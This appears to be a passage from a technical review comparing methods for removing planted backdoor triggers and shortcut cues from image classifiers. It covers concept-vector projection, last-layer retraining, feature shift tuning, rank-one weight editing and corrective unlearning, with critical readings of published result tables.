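Bareeva and colleagues attribute the ResNet18 result to *entanglement*, an overlap between the directions that represent different concepts. They measured the activations of clean bird images along the green-box CAV and found high values for class 1 birds, even though these images contained no box. P-ClArC reduced these values to the average for clean class 0 birds, so the network classified class 1 birds as class 0, much as in the two-dimensional example.

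A backdoor should produce some overlap of this kind, because the false labels train the network to treat the box as evidence for class 1. The "backdoor direction" that Abad and colleagues computed from triggered and clean images is a pattern-based CAV scaled to length 1. When they moved clean images along it, the network chose the target class.

Entanglement explains the results for the other two networks less well. After the projection, VGG16 predicted class 1 every time, the opposite of what the overlap produced in ResNet18. The F1 score for EfficientNet-B0 implies that the newly misclassified birds were also class 0 birds predicted as class 1. VGG16 has several layers after its last convolution, and they may react unpredictably to activations unlike any that occurred in training. Bareeva and colleagues say only that suppressing a single direction may not be enough.

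The shortcut networks also had entangled directions, but in a different pattern. In EfficientNet-B0, the similarity between the ten objects' CAVs and the classes' average directions ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. Although the objects had appeared only with class 0, half of their CAVs pointed away from class 0, and five of the ten overlapped most strongly with class 2. The network's use of the objects as evidence for class 0 therefore cannot fully explain the overlap.

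An earlier experiment by Anders and colleagues also suggests that triggers and simulated shortcuts affect activations differently. They put a small grey patch on CIFAR-10 images and trained one network for each condition. For the shortcut, they marked 25% of the airplanes, and for the backdoor, they marked 10% of all images and relabelled them as airplanes. They then found the direction in which the activations of images labelled "airplane" varied most, and tried to use it to pick out the marked ones. This worked perfectly for the backdoor but hardly better than chance for the shortcut.

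Anders and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, since only the patch connects a relabelled truck with airplanes. But the backdoor data also had about four times as many marked images, which made up roughly half of the images labelled "airplane". A feature present in half of a class is easier to find by its variance than one present in a quarter of it.

### What the two columns can and cannot be compared on

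After suppression, the ResNet18 network in each condition gave one answer for every bird. Clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1% in the backdoor condition, which has two classes, and from 93.3% to 3.6% in the shortcut condition, which has ten. A constant answer gets these same final scores, so the drop is larger in the shortcut condition because of the number and proportions of classes in the test sets.

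The two conditions also differ in the number of cues. P-ClArC removed one direction from the backdoored networks and ten from the others. Bareeva and colleagues found that VGG16's clean accuracy fell as they suppressed more objects. Some of the damage in the shortcut condition is therefore due to suppressing many cues, and suppressing ten triggers could cause such damage too.

Before any correction, the networks also relied more on the green box than on the shortcut objects, with 23% to 37% of the relevance falling on the box and only 4% to 5% on the objects. Accuracy on images with the cue means opposite things in the two conditions, so the last column of the table could not have shown a repair. All the test birds with the special objects belonged to class 0. Adding the objects to images of other species would have shown how strongly the networks relied on them and whether R-ClArC reduced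 this.

The label flips are only one of several differences between the conditions, so isolating their effect would require using the same species and a single object in both. Within each condition, the comparison between P-ClArC and R-ClArC is sound because it uses the same network and test pictures.

### A natural shortcut used as an attack

Bareeva and colleagues also tested the methods on ISIC2019, which has 25,331 images in eight classes. They suppressed three cues that occur naturally in the archive: coloured patches, skin markings and reflections of the lamp. The reflections are associated with benign keratosis, a harmless growth. They tested on the original images, and also with a reflection superimposed on every test image.

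The second test adds the cue to images at test time, as an attacker who had discovered the shortcut could. It differs from a backdoor evaluation because nobody planted the cue or changed a label in the training data, and from an ordinary shortcut evaluation because someone adds the cue deliberately. The table gives accuracy and F1 in percent for images without any of the cues and for images with the added reflection.

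| Network | Correction | Clean accuracy | Clean F1 | Accuracy with added reflection | F1 with added reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | none | 83.3 | 79.4 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| | P-ClArC | 61.0 | 21.5 | 45.1 | 14.4 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 83.3 | 79.1 | 59.5 | 52.4 |
| | R-ClArC, cue | 83.0 | 79.0 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 83.0 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| VGG16 | none | 79.5 | 73.2 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
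| | P-ClArC | 63.8 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 24.3 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 78.2 | 72.4 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| | R-ClArC, cue | 79.2 | 72.4 | 27.6 | 15.4 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 79.2 | 73.0 | 27.4 | 20.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 85.3 | 82.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| | P-ClArC | 51.5 | 8.5 | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 78.6 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| | R-ClArC, cue | 83.5 | 79.8 | 59.8 | 45.1 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 84.4 | 81.2 | 63.0 | 56.3 |

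Adding the reflection lowered VGG16's accuracy from 79.5% to 20.1%, so a natural shortcut can be nearly as useful to an attacker as a planted trigger. The other two networks lost less accuracy. This may be partly because the team used heatmaps from a VGG16 to cut the reflections out of the original images, so the cut-outs may contain just what that kind of network responds to.

P-ClArC again produced a constant answer in EfficientNet-B0. The reported F1 of 8.5% is what a network would get over eight classes if it always predicted a class with 51.5% of the images, and ordinary moles make up about half of the archive. P-ClArC's best result was in VGG16, where it raised accuracy on images with the reflection to 56.8%, the highest figure for that network, but always answering "mole" would score about 52%. R-ClArC with the class condition had a lower accuracy, 47.7%, but a better F1, because the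 network still recognised more of the rarer classes.

That version did best overall. In ResNet18 and VGG16, it raised both accuracy and F1 on images with the reflection and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. In EfficientNet-B0, it raised accuracy with the reflection but lowered F1 and reduced clean accuracy by 6.7 points. Bareeva and colleagues report that R-ClArC consistently outperforms the uncorrected networks in this test. That holds for the class condition when measured by accuracy, but the cue condition made ResNet18 slightly worse and the combined version barely changed it.

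In VGG16, the share of relevance on the reflection fell from 46.3% to 38.6% with the cue condition and to 27.2% with the class condition, although the cue condition should have been ideal because every image contained the reflection. Its detector probably missed many of the pasted reflections. The detector was 92% to 98% accurate on images held back from its training data, but those contained natural reflections. An attacker could aim for such misses by making a cue that still influences the classifier but looks unfamiliar to the detector.

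On images in which the cues occurred naturally, the corrections made little difference in ResNet18 and VGG16, where accuracy stayed between 77% and 84%. All the percentages for this group are multiples of 1/56, so it may have contained as few as 56 images, in which case a single image would change accuracy by 1.8 points. In EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on these images fell from 83.9% to about 60% with every version of the correction. Because the cues mostly accompany the correct class, some loss would be expected if the network stopped using them, but a loss this large suggests that it also lost valid features.

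### Separating the directions

R-ClArC limits how many images the projection affects but does not improve the projection itself. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and four other corrections on small, heavily biased datasets. They warn that entanglement is most likely when data are scarce, and that finding a suitable layer can take a lot of tuning. The most consistent method in their comparison adds edited images to the training data. They left out R-ClArC because it was too recent. They also found that SpRAy, which sorts images by their heatmaps, did poorly at labeling the cue automatically when some combinations of cue and class were very rare. Such labels are needed to compute the CAV that is suppressed.

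Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to improve the CAVs. Concepts that often appear together, such as neckties and moustaches in photographs of celebrities, tend to get similar CAVs, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. Erogullari and colleagues therefore compute the CAVs of all labelled concepts jointly and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

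L_CAV is the ordinary loss for pattern-based CAVs. The rows of C are the CAVs, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarities between them, and I is the identity matrix. The added penalty is zero when all the CAVs are orthogonal, and α sets its weight. In a VGG16 trained on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the CAVs almost perfectly orthogonal, and they still identified their concepts about as well as before, or slightly better. With much larger values, the CAVs no longer matched their concepts.

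To test the effect on P-ClArC, they trained a network to recognise blond hair and put a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, to entangle the two objects. They gave pairs of entangled concepts 100 times the normal weight in the penalty. P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp CAV improved accuracy on images with a timestamp only slightly and lowered accuracy on clean images considerably. With the disentangled CAV, the network did well on both kinds of image. The method can separate and protect only labelled concepts, which here were CelebA's 40 attributes and the two added objects.

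This experiment used a simulated shortcut, in which the timestamp and the box overlapped because they appeared together. In a backdoor, the trigger overlaps with the target class, and that overlap may make the attack work. In the two-dimensional example, making the trigger's CAV orthogonal to the difference between the birds changes the CAV from (1, 1) to (0, 1). P-ClArC then leaves all the clean birds in place, but it moves a class 0 bird with the trigger from (1, 2) to (1, 0), where the clean class 1 birds lie, so the attack still succeeds.

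## Fine-tuning, last-layer retraining and weight editing

Fine-tuning and weight editing change a network's weights, whereas P-ClArC and R-ClArC leave them as they are. How much has to change depends on what the network has learned. If it already represents the right features but relies too much on the cue, refitting the final layer should be enough.

### Refitting the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Bird and background match in 95% of the training images. A network trained on all of these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, and one trained only on the matching images had 38.4%. On test images with plain grey backgrounds, however, the two networks scored 93.7% and 94%, close to the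 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Both had learned to recognise the birds, even though their predictions often followed the background.

This suggested a simple correction, *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Put together a small *group-balanced* set, in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. The rarest combination determines its size.
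3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to this set by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights drives those of unhelpful features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data, because reusing training images worked less well. They fitted the last layer to ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on two image and two text datasets. Group DRO needs cue labels for the whole training set, while DFR needs them only for the validation data.

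| Dataset | Task | Cue | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | negation words | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | mention of a social group | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Some loss is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue is useful.

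DFR can only reweight features that the network has learned. To see when DFR fails, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks ignored the harder picture and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new linear classifier on their features could still identify the harder picture if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the top digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, the new classifier succeeded in all three cases.

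The last layer may also lack useful features that earlier layers contain. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore refit the classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### The same step on a backdoored network

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, retrained the last layer of backdoored ResNet-18 networks on clean, held-out CIFAR-10 images amounting to 2% of the training set. When the attacker had poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data, the ASR fell below 5% for all four attacks they tried, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.5 points. Retraining only the last layer did better than retraining the whole network.

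It failed at low poisoning rates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, when 1% of the training data is poisoned. BadNet is the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, and Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image. SSBA uses a different invisible trigger for each image, and Label-Consistent is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.

| Correction | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | Label-Consistent |
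|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 98.1 | 79.5 | 99.2 |
| last layer retrained | 100 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 100.0 |
| all layers retrained | 99.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 94.8 |
| last layer reset, all layers retrained | 16.7 | 61.2 | 21.0 | 89.9 |
| last layer reset and frozen, the rest retrained | 3.2 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 65.0 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to entanglement between the features of triggered and clean images. In their two-dimensional plots of the features that reach the last layer, images with the Blended trigger formed their own cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%. At 1%, they lay among the genuine images of the target class, which was "airplane" in CIFAR-10. If a truck with the trigger produces nearly the same features as an airplane, no final layer can classify the two differently. The poisoning rate plausibly matters because, at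 10%, the training set has about as many triggered images labelled "airplane" as real airplanes, whereas at 1% it has a tenth as many.

Two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The experiments that reset the last layer are better evidence. Freezing a random final layer forces the earlier layers to rearrange their features to fit it. This lowered the attack success rate far more than retraining every layer from the backdoored weights, but it also reduced clean accuracy by almost 3 points.

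### Clean images are not counterexamples

These two papers differ in their retraining data as well as in the type of cue, so together they don't show that last-layer retraining works for shortcuts and fails for rare triggers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes DFR's balanced set as "a small dataset unaffected by spurious features", which would fit Min and colleagues' clean images equally well. But the cue is common in a balanced set. For traffic signs, half of the images would have the yellow square, split evenly between stop signs and speed limits, while clean images would have no squares.

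In the linear traffic-sign model with a content weight of 1, only a cue weight of zero gives all four kinds of sign in a balanced set the required margin. Retraining the backdoored model on clean signs leaves the cue weight at 2, unless training starts again from zero or penalises large weights. DFR uses counterexamples, a new last layer and a penalty, whereas Min and colleagues started from the attacker's weights.

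Clean images did help at a poisoning rate of 10%, although by this reasoning they shouldn't have. This is presumably because real clean images vary a little along the trigger's direction, so retraining on them with a high learning rate also changes the weights in that direction. If triggered images form a separate cluster, the last layer can treat them differently, but retraining on clean data does little to make it do so.

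To separate these explanations, one could take a network trained with 1% poisoning and refit its last layer on triggered images with their true labels, but neither team did this. If refitting removed the backdoor, the problem was a lack of counterexamples; otherwise, it was entanglement. The matching test for a shortcut would refit the last layer on images without the cue, such as skin lesions without coloured patches. DFR itself can't be applied to the ISIC archive without inserting patches, because no malignant lesion there has one.

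### Forcing the features to move

*Feature Shift Tuning* (FST), Min and colleagues' own method, also starts with a randomly reset last layer, but trains the whole network. It solves

minimise over θ and w:  E[ L( f(w; φ(θ; x)), y ) ] + α⟨w, w₀⟩,  subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

- φ(θ; x) stands for the features that the earlier layers, with weights θ, compute from a clean image x.
- f is the last layer, with weights w, and w₀ are its weights in the backdoored network.
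- L is the ordinary classification loss for the true label y.
- ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the inner product of the new and old weights, and α sets how much it counts.

Since both sets of weights have the same length, the inner product depends only on the angle between them. Minimising the inner product turns the new last layer away from the old one, and the earlier layers have to produce different features for the classification loss to stay low. The fixed length stops the network from lowering the penalty indefinitely by making w larger.

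Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST lowered the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. It took ten epochs and still worked with only 50 clean images. Results were similar on traffic signs. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger pretrained network, the average ASR fell to 0.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 79.7%.

Some of these attack success rates (ASRs) look suspiciously low. Against BadNet at 1%, only about one in 10,000 triggered images still went to the target class. A network with 92.8% accuracy whose errors were spread evenly would put about 80 in 10,000 there. The corrected network may therefore still respond to the trigger by avoiding the target class. Min and colleagues measured only ASR and clean accuracy; recovery accuracy would help show whether this is happening.

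A later test also suggests that part of the backdoor remains. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) trains corrected networks for a few more epochs to try to revive the backdoor. A clean network does not learn a backdoor that quickly, but in networks corrected with FST the ASR recovered to about 85% on average. With a leading pruning method, it recovered to 82%. The only correction that withstood this training requires full knowledge of the trigger, which a defender rarely has. FST has nevertheless become a baseline outside image classification, for instance in *PBP* (2024), which addresses backdoors in malware classifiers.

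### Editing a layer with a single pair of images

If the correct response is already in the network, it may be possible to write it into the weights directly. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from a pair of images that differ only in the cue. They treat a layer with weights W as a memory that returns a value v = Wk for each key k, where the key is the vector of activations entering the layer. The edit gives the image with the cue the value that belongs to its clean twin:

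W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

- k* is the key of the image with the cue.
- C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys from the training data, so it records which activations are common and which occur together.
- Λ is a vector chosen to bring W′k* as close as possible to v*, the layer's output for the clean twin.

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Hence the name *rank-one editing*.

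The backdoored traffic-sign model, whose weights are 1 for the content and 2 for the cue, can be treated as a layer with one output. If K contains nine clean signs and one stop sign with a square, the rows of C are (10, −1) and (−1, 1). The marked sign has the key k* = (−1, 1) and the output +1, while its clean twin has the output −1. Since C⁻¹k* = (0, 1), the edit changes only the cue weight. Lowering the output from +1 to −1 requires Λ = −2, so the new weights are (1, 0), which removes the backdoor. If the edit followed k* and ignored C, the new weights would be (2, 1), and the model would classify this sign correctly but still use the square.

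The same calculation for the full shortcut also sets the cue weight to zero, which leaves that model's boundary off centre.

In a deep network, someone also has to decide which layer to edit. Earlier work usually chose the last convolutional layer, but Yang and colleagues found that the best choice varied with the dataset and the cue. Their method works as follows:

1. Move step by step from the image with the cue to its clean twin, and attribute the change in the prediction to the activations in each layer. The attributions in every layer add up to the same total, so the layers are comparable.
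2. Combine each layer's attributions with the direction C⁻¹k*, and select the layer with the largest result.
3. Edit that layer, then measure the remaining difference between the two predictions and the loss of accuracy.
4. Repeat until the difference is small enough or the accuracy loss exceeds a set budget.

They edited every layer separately to check the method's choice of layer. The method had picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks.

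### One logo in both conditions

Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 come closer to a controlled comparison than those of Bareeva and colleagues. They used ResNet-18 and a half-transparent Firefox logo in both conditions. For the backdoor, they put the logo on 1% of the training images (about 500) and relabelled them as the first class. For the simulated shortcut, they put it on half of the first class (about 2,500 images) and kept the labels. The conditions therefore differ in the number of marked images as well as in the labelling. They also differ in the accuracy loss allowed during correction, which was 3% for the backdoor and 7% for the shortcut.

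The table gives all results in percent. "Clean" and "with logo" are accuracies on the affected class, and the gap is the difference between them in percentage points. The number in brackets is the number of cleaned images each correction used. Fine-tuning retrained the last convolutional layer. A-ClArC adds the cue's direction to every image and then retrains the later layers so that they stop using it. P-ClArC removes the direction instead.

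| Correction | Backdoor: overall accuracy | Backdoor: ASR | Shortcut: overall accuracy | Shortcut: clean | Shortcut: with logo | Shortcut: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.67 | 99.94 | 94.00 | 94.42 | 100.00 | 5.58 |
| fine-tuning (20) | 91.58 | 13.22 | 93.47 | 88.97 | 99.62 | 10.65 |
| P-ClArC (20) | 89.97 | 6.21 | 88.29 | 16.89 | 17.12 | 0.23 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 92.53 | 6.32 | 92.41 | 76.77 | 79.34 | 2.57 |
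| rank-one edit, last layer (1) | 92.93 | 2.57 | 93.19 | 96.65 | 98.88 | 2.23 |
| rank-one edit, chosen layers (1) | 93.65 | 1.34 | 92.93 | 94.29 | 96.15 | 1.86 |
| rank-one edit, chosen layers (20) | 93.61 | 0.26 | 93.99 | 94.30 | 94.42 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor but widened the shortcut gap, because the network became worse at recognising the class without the logo while its accuracy on images with the logo hardly changed. The same happened with a second logo, where the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 9.7% and the shortcut gap rose from 2.5 to 6.6 points. On ImageNet, with the Firefox logo on 60% of the images in one class, the gap stayed at 10.4 points while accuracy fell by about 17 points both with and without the logo.

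The backdoor result is hard to reconcile with that of Min and colleagues, who retrained all layers on many more clean images and still measured an ASR of 82.4% for a blended trigger at the same poisoning rate. Their trigger was fainter, mixed in at 20% instead of 50%, and the two teams retrained different layers. Whatever the reason, "fine-tuning" covers several methods, and their success rates vary even for one type of attack.

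P-ClArC's shortcut gap is small because the network missed about five in six images of the affected class with or without the logo. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.7 points because the other nine classes make up most of the test set. For the backdoor condition, Yang and colleagues report overall accuracy but not accuracy on the target class, so a similar failure on that class could go unnoticed and would lower the ASR on its own. The 6.21% therefore can't be taken as evidence that P-ClArC works better on triggers than on shortcuts.

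Rank-one editing did well in both conditions, even with a single pair of images. When several versions of the trigger had been planted at different positions in the image, an edit based on the bottom-right version lowered the ASR of the others from over 99% to about 9%. The main drawback is that the method needs both the poisoned image and the original. Experimenters who insert a logo have the original, but a defender who finds a poisoned image would have to reconstruct the clean one.

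The shortcut test used the logo only on images of the affected class and had no insertion test, so the two halves of the table measure different kinds of reliance.

### Real patches and a standard benchmark

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shortcuts are simulated. For a natural shortcut, Yang and colleagues used the coloured patches in ISIC archive images, and made clean copies of the images by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same image. They trained an EfficientNet-B4 to separate benign from malignant lesions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

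| Correction | Overall | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| fine-tuning (10) | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| fine-tuning (20) | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| rank-one edit, last layer (10) | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| rank-one edit, chosen layers (10) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap for the natural shortcut but widened it for the simulated shortcut on CIFAR-10. The natural shortcut was also much stronger before fine-tuning. A correction's effect on a simulated shortcut therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on a natural one.

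The best edit closed the gap almost entirely by lowering accuracy on images with patches, while accuracy on images without them did not change. This would be expected if the network stopped using the patch and learned nothing new about lesions. The ranking of the last three rows is uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit groups of 200 images, and a gap between independent groups of that size has a standard error of about 5 points. These results do not include malignant lesions with a patch.

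On Waterbirds, editing raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 62.9% to 69.2%, compared with 63.6% for Group DRO. But with a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, Group DRO reaches 91.4% and DFR 92.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' table. The first comparison is weak evidence that editing is better, because Group DRO had almost no effect in it.

### When counterexamples are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under conditions that are hard for all of them. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, and the rarest combinations of class and cue have eight training and two validation images each. The cue appears in 2% of one class and in either 98% of the other (the symmetric versions) or half of it (the asymmetric versions). The exception is Follicles, a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which they left unchanged. The task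 there is to tell growing follicles from dormant ones, and size is a natural shortcut.

Besides DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC, they tested two methods that retrain the network with the help of explanations. *RR-ClArC* adds a penalty to the classification loss:

L = L_class + λ( v · ∇ₐ[ m · f(a) ] )².

Here a is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is the CAV, f(a) is the vector of class scores that the remaining layers compute, and m contains a weight for each class. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a raises the weighted score fastest. The penalty is zero when moving along the CAV has no effect on that score, so training makes the network insensitive to the cue.

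*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) creates counterexamples by using an image generator to alter each training image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then decides whether the image's true class has changed. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the new image to the training set with its original label and retrains the last layer on the enlarged set.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and cue when the true cue labels were available. Every network is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

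| Dataset | Cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | background brightness | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | opacity of a watermark | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
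| Blond, symmetric | gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | gender | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | colour cast of a hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | colour cast of a hospital | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

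P-ClArC improved every network here but collapsed in Yang and colleagues' shortcut test. One likely reason for the difference is that Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the network after the projection and searched for the best layer.

DFR did worst on average, but it was tested in a weakened form. For a fair comparison, all methods used the same data, so DFR's balanced set came from the training images and usually contained only 32 of them. The network had already memorised most of these sets perfectly, so the loss started close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially got 81.6% of them right, DFR gained 10 points. Delzer and Bender also retrained the existing last layer without a penalty, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new one with a penalty.

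They suggest that changing only the last layer may not be enough to correct for simple cues such as the background in Squares, but their own results are evidence against this. CFKD also retrained only the last layer of the same network, and it reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR. The features were evidently good enough, and DFR lacked counterexamples that the network hadn't memorised.

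CFKD had an advantage, though, because its teacher was a second network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. A real expert would have to judge about 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of 1,000 originals. CFKD also failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels, they got usable ones for only five of the nine datasets, mostly by outlining clusters by hand. The SpRAy labels hurt RR-ClArC most. On Follicles, its average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network, while DFR's fell from 82.7% to 76.1%. Wrong labels lowered accuracy partly by leading to poor choices of settings. With two validation images in a group, one image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5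 points, so a poor setting can easily score highest. On symmetric Smiling, one of the rejected RR-ClArC settings would have done about as well as the best one found with true labels.

Delzer and Bender call their biased datasets "poisoned", but nobody changed labels to create the bias. In the terms used here, the datasets contain simulated or natural shortcuts, so the ranking of the methods is not direct evidence about backdoors. With false labels, methods that rely on groups could even do harm. If stop signs with a square are labeled "speed limit", they form a small group in the "speed limit" class. Group DRO would give that group more weight whenever its loss was high, which would strengthen the trigger's effect. DFR could not build a balanced set until someone had corrected the labels, because no sign with a square is labeled "stop".

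## Unlearning the examples that taught the cue

A developer who learns after training that someone tampered with the data has usually found only some of the corrupted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines *corrective unlearning* as removing the effect of all the corrupted examples, including those that nobody has found. The developer starts with the trained network, its training data and the corrupted examples found so far. Earlier research on unlearning mostly served privacy law, where a user names the data to delete and the ideal result is the network that one would get by retraining from scratch without that data.

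Goel and colleagues assume that the found examples are a random sample of the corrupted ones, as they would be if the developer had carefully checked a random part of the dataset. They also assume that nobody has flagged a clean example by mistake. They measure accuracy on new inputs of the affected kind, judged by the true labels, and accuracy on all other inputs. For a backdoor, the affected inputs are those with the trigger, so the first measure is essentially recovery accuracy.

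### Two kinds of bad example

One of their two tests uses the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, whitening a few pixels in the corner of 1% of the training images and relabelling those images as class 0. The other test, *interclass confusion*, swaps the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. The images are unchanged, so this test contains no cue, and careless annotators could produce the same errors.

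The table summarises the results by the share of bad examples found. The last two columns give the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on unaffected CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | What it does | Trigger | Interclass confusion | Unaffected images, trigger | Unaffected images, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | trains a new network without the found examples | no gain below 80% found | steady gain as more are found | +0.75 | +0.44 |
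| Fine-tuning | continues training without them | poor | better than SCRUB | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| SCRUB | moves away from the old outputs on the found examples, stays close to them on the rest | poor, but better than fine-tuning | worse than fine-tuning | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| Bad Teacher | trains towards random outputs on the found examples | poor | poor | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| SSD | shrinks weights that matter mainly for the found examples | works with 10% found | no gain | −8.94 | −1.63 |

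Retraining fails to remove the backdoor because the network relearns the trigger from the poisoned images that remain. If the developer finds 80% of the 500 poisoned images, 100 are left, and Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 to plant a backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Mislabelled cats, however, share no pattern, and each one blurs the boundary between cats and dogs only a little, so finding half of them removes a good part of the damage. Continued training is even less reliable than retraining. It left rare cues in place even after Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri had deleted every example that contained them.

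SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of tissue images with only two classes, where moving away from a false label always leads to the true one.

### Finding the weights that hold the trigger

*Selective Synaptic Dampening* (SSD) was the only method that worked on the trigger with few examples found. Let Fᵢ be the importance of weight θᵢ for the found examples, measured by the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and let Iᵢ be its importance for the other data. If Fᵢ > κIᵢ, SSD makes the replacement

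θᵢ → θᵢ · min( λIᵢ / Fᵢ, 1 ).

The threshold κ determines how many weights change, and λ how much they shrink. Undiscovered triggered images barely affect this calculation, because Iᵢ is an average over tens of thousands of images and only a few hundred of them are undiscovered triggered ones. Goel and colleagues plotted the ratios Fᵢ/Iᵢ for both tests. With the trigger, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, while under interclass confusion no ratio reached 200. This supports their explanation that a small group of weights links the trigger to class 0, whereas the confusion of two classes is spread over many weights.

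*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved SSD in two ways. It estimates importance with a formula that produces fewer extreme values, since an estimate of Iᵢ that is wrongly close to zero makes SSD shrink a weight the network needs. It also uses a new stopping rule, altering more and more weights until the network gives the false label to only a fifth as many of the found examples as before. It stops short of zero because some triggered images do belong to the target class. Accuracy on the remaining training data is a poor guide to when to stop, because that data still contains triggered images with false labels. When the backdoor disappears, the network assigns these images to their true classes, which counts as a loss of accuracy.

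The paper calls returning a poisoned image to its true class *healing*, rather than just forgetting the false one. It reports healing as a percentage of what retraining achieves with every poisoned image removed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over three poisoning rates and with 10% to 100% of the poisoned images found, Potion healed 93.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. SSD healed 83.4% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Retraining without the found images healed 40.7%, compared with 18.2% for doing nothing. Given a single poisoned image, Potion still healed 68.0%, while SSD had no effect.

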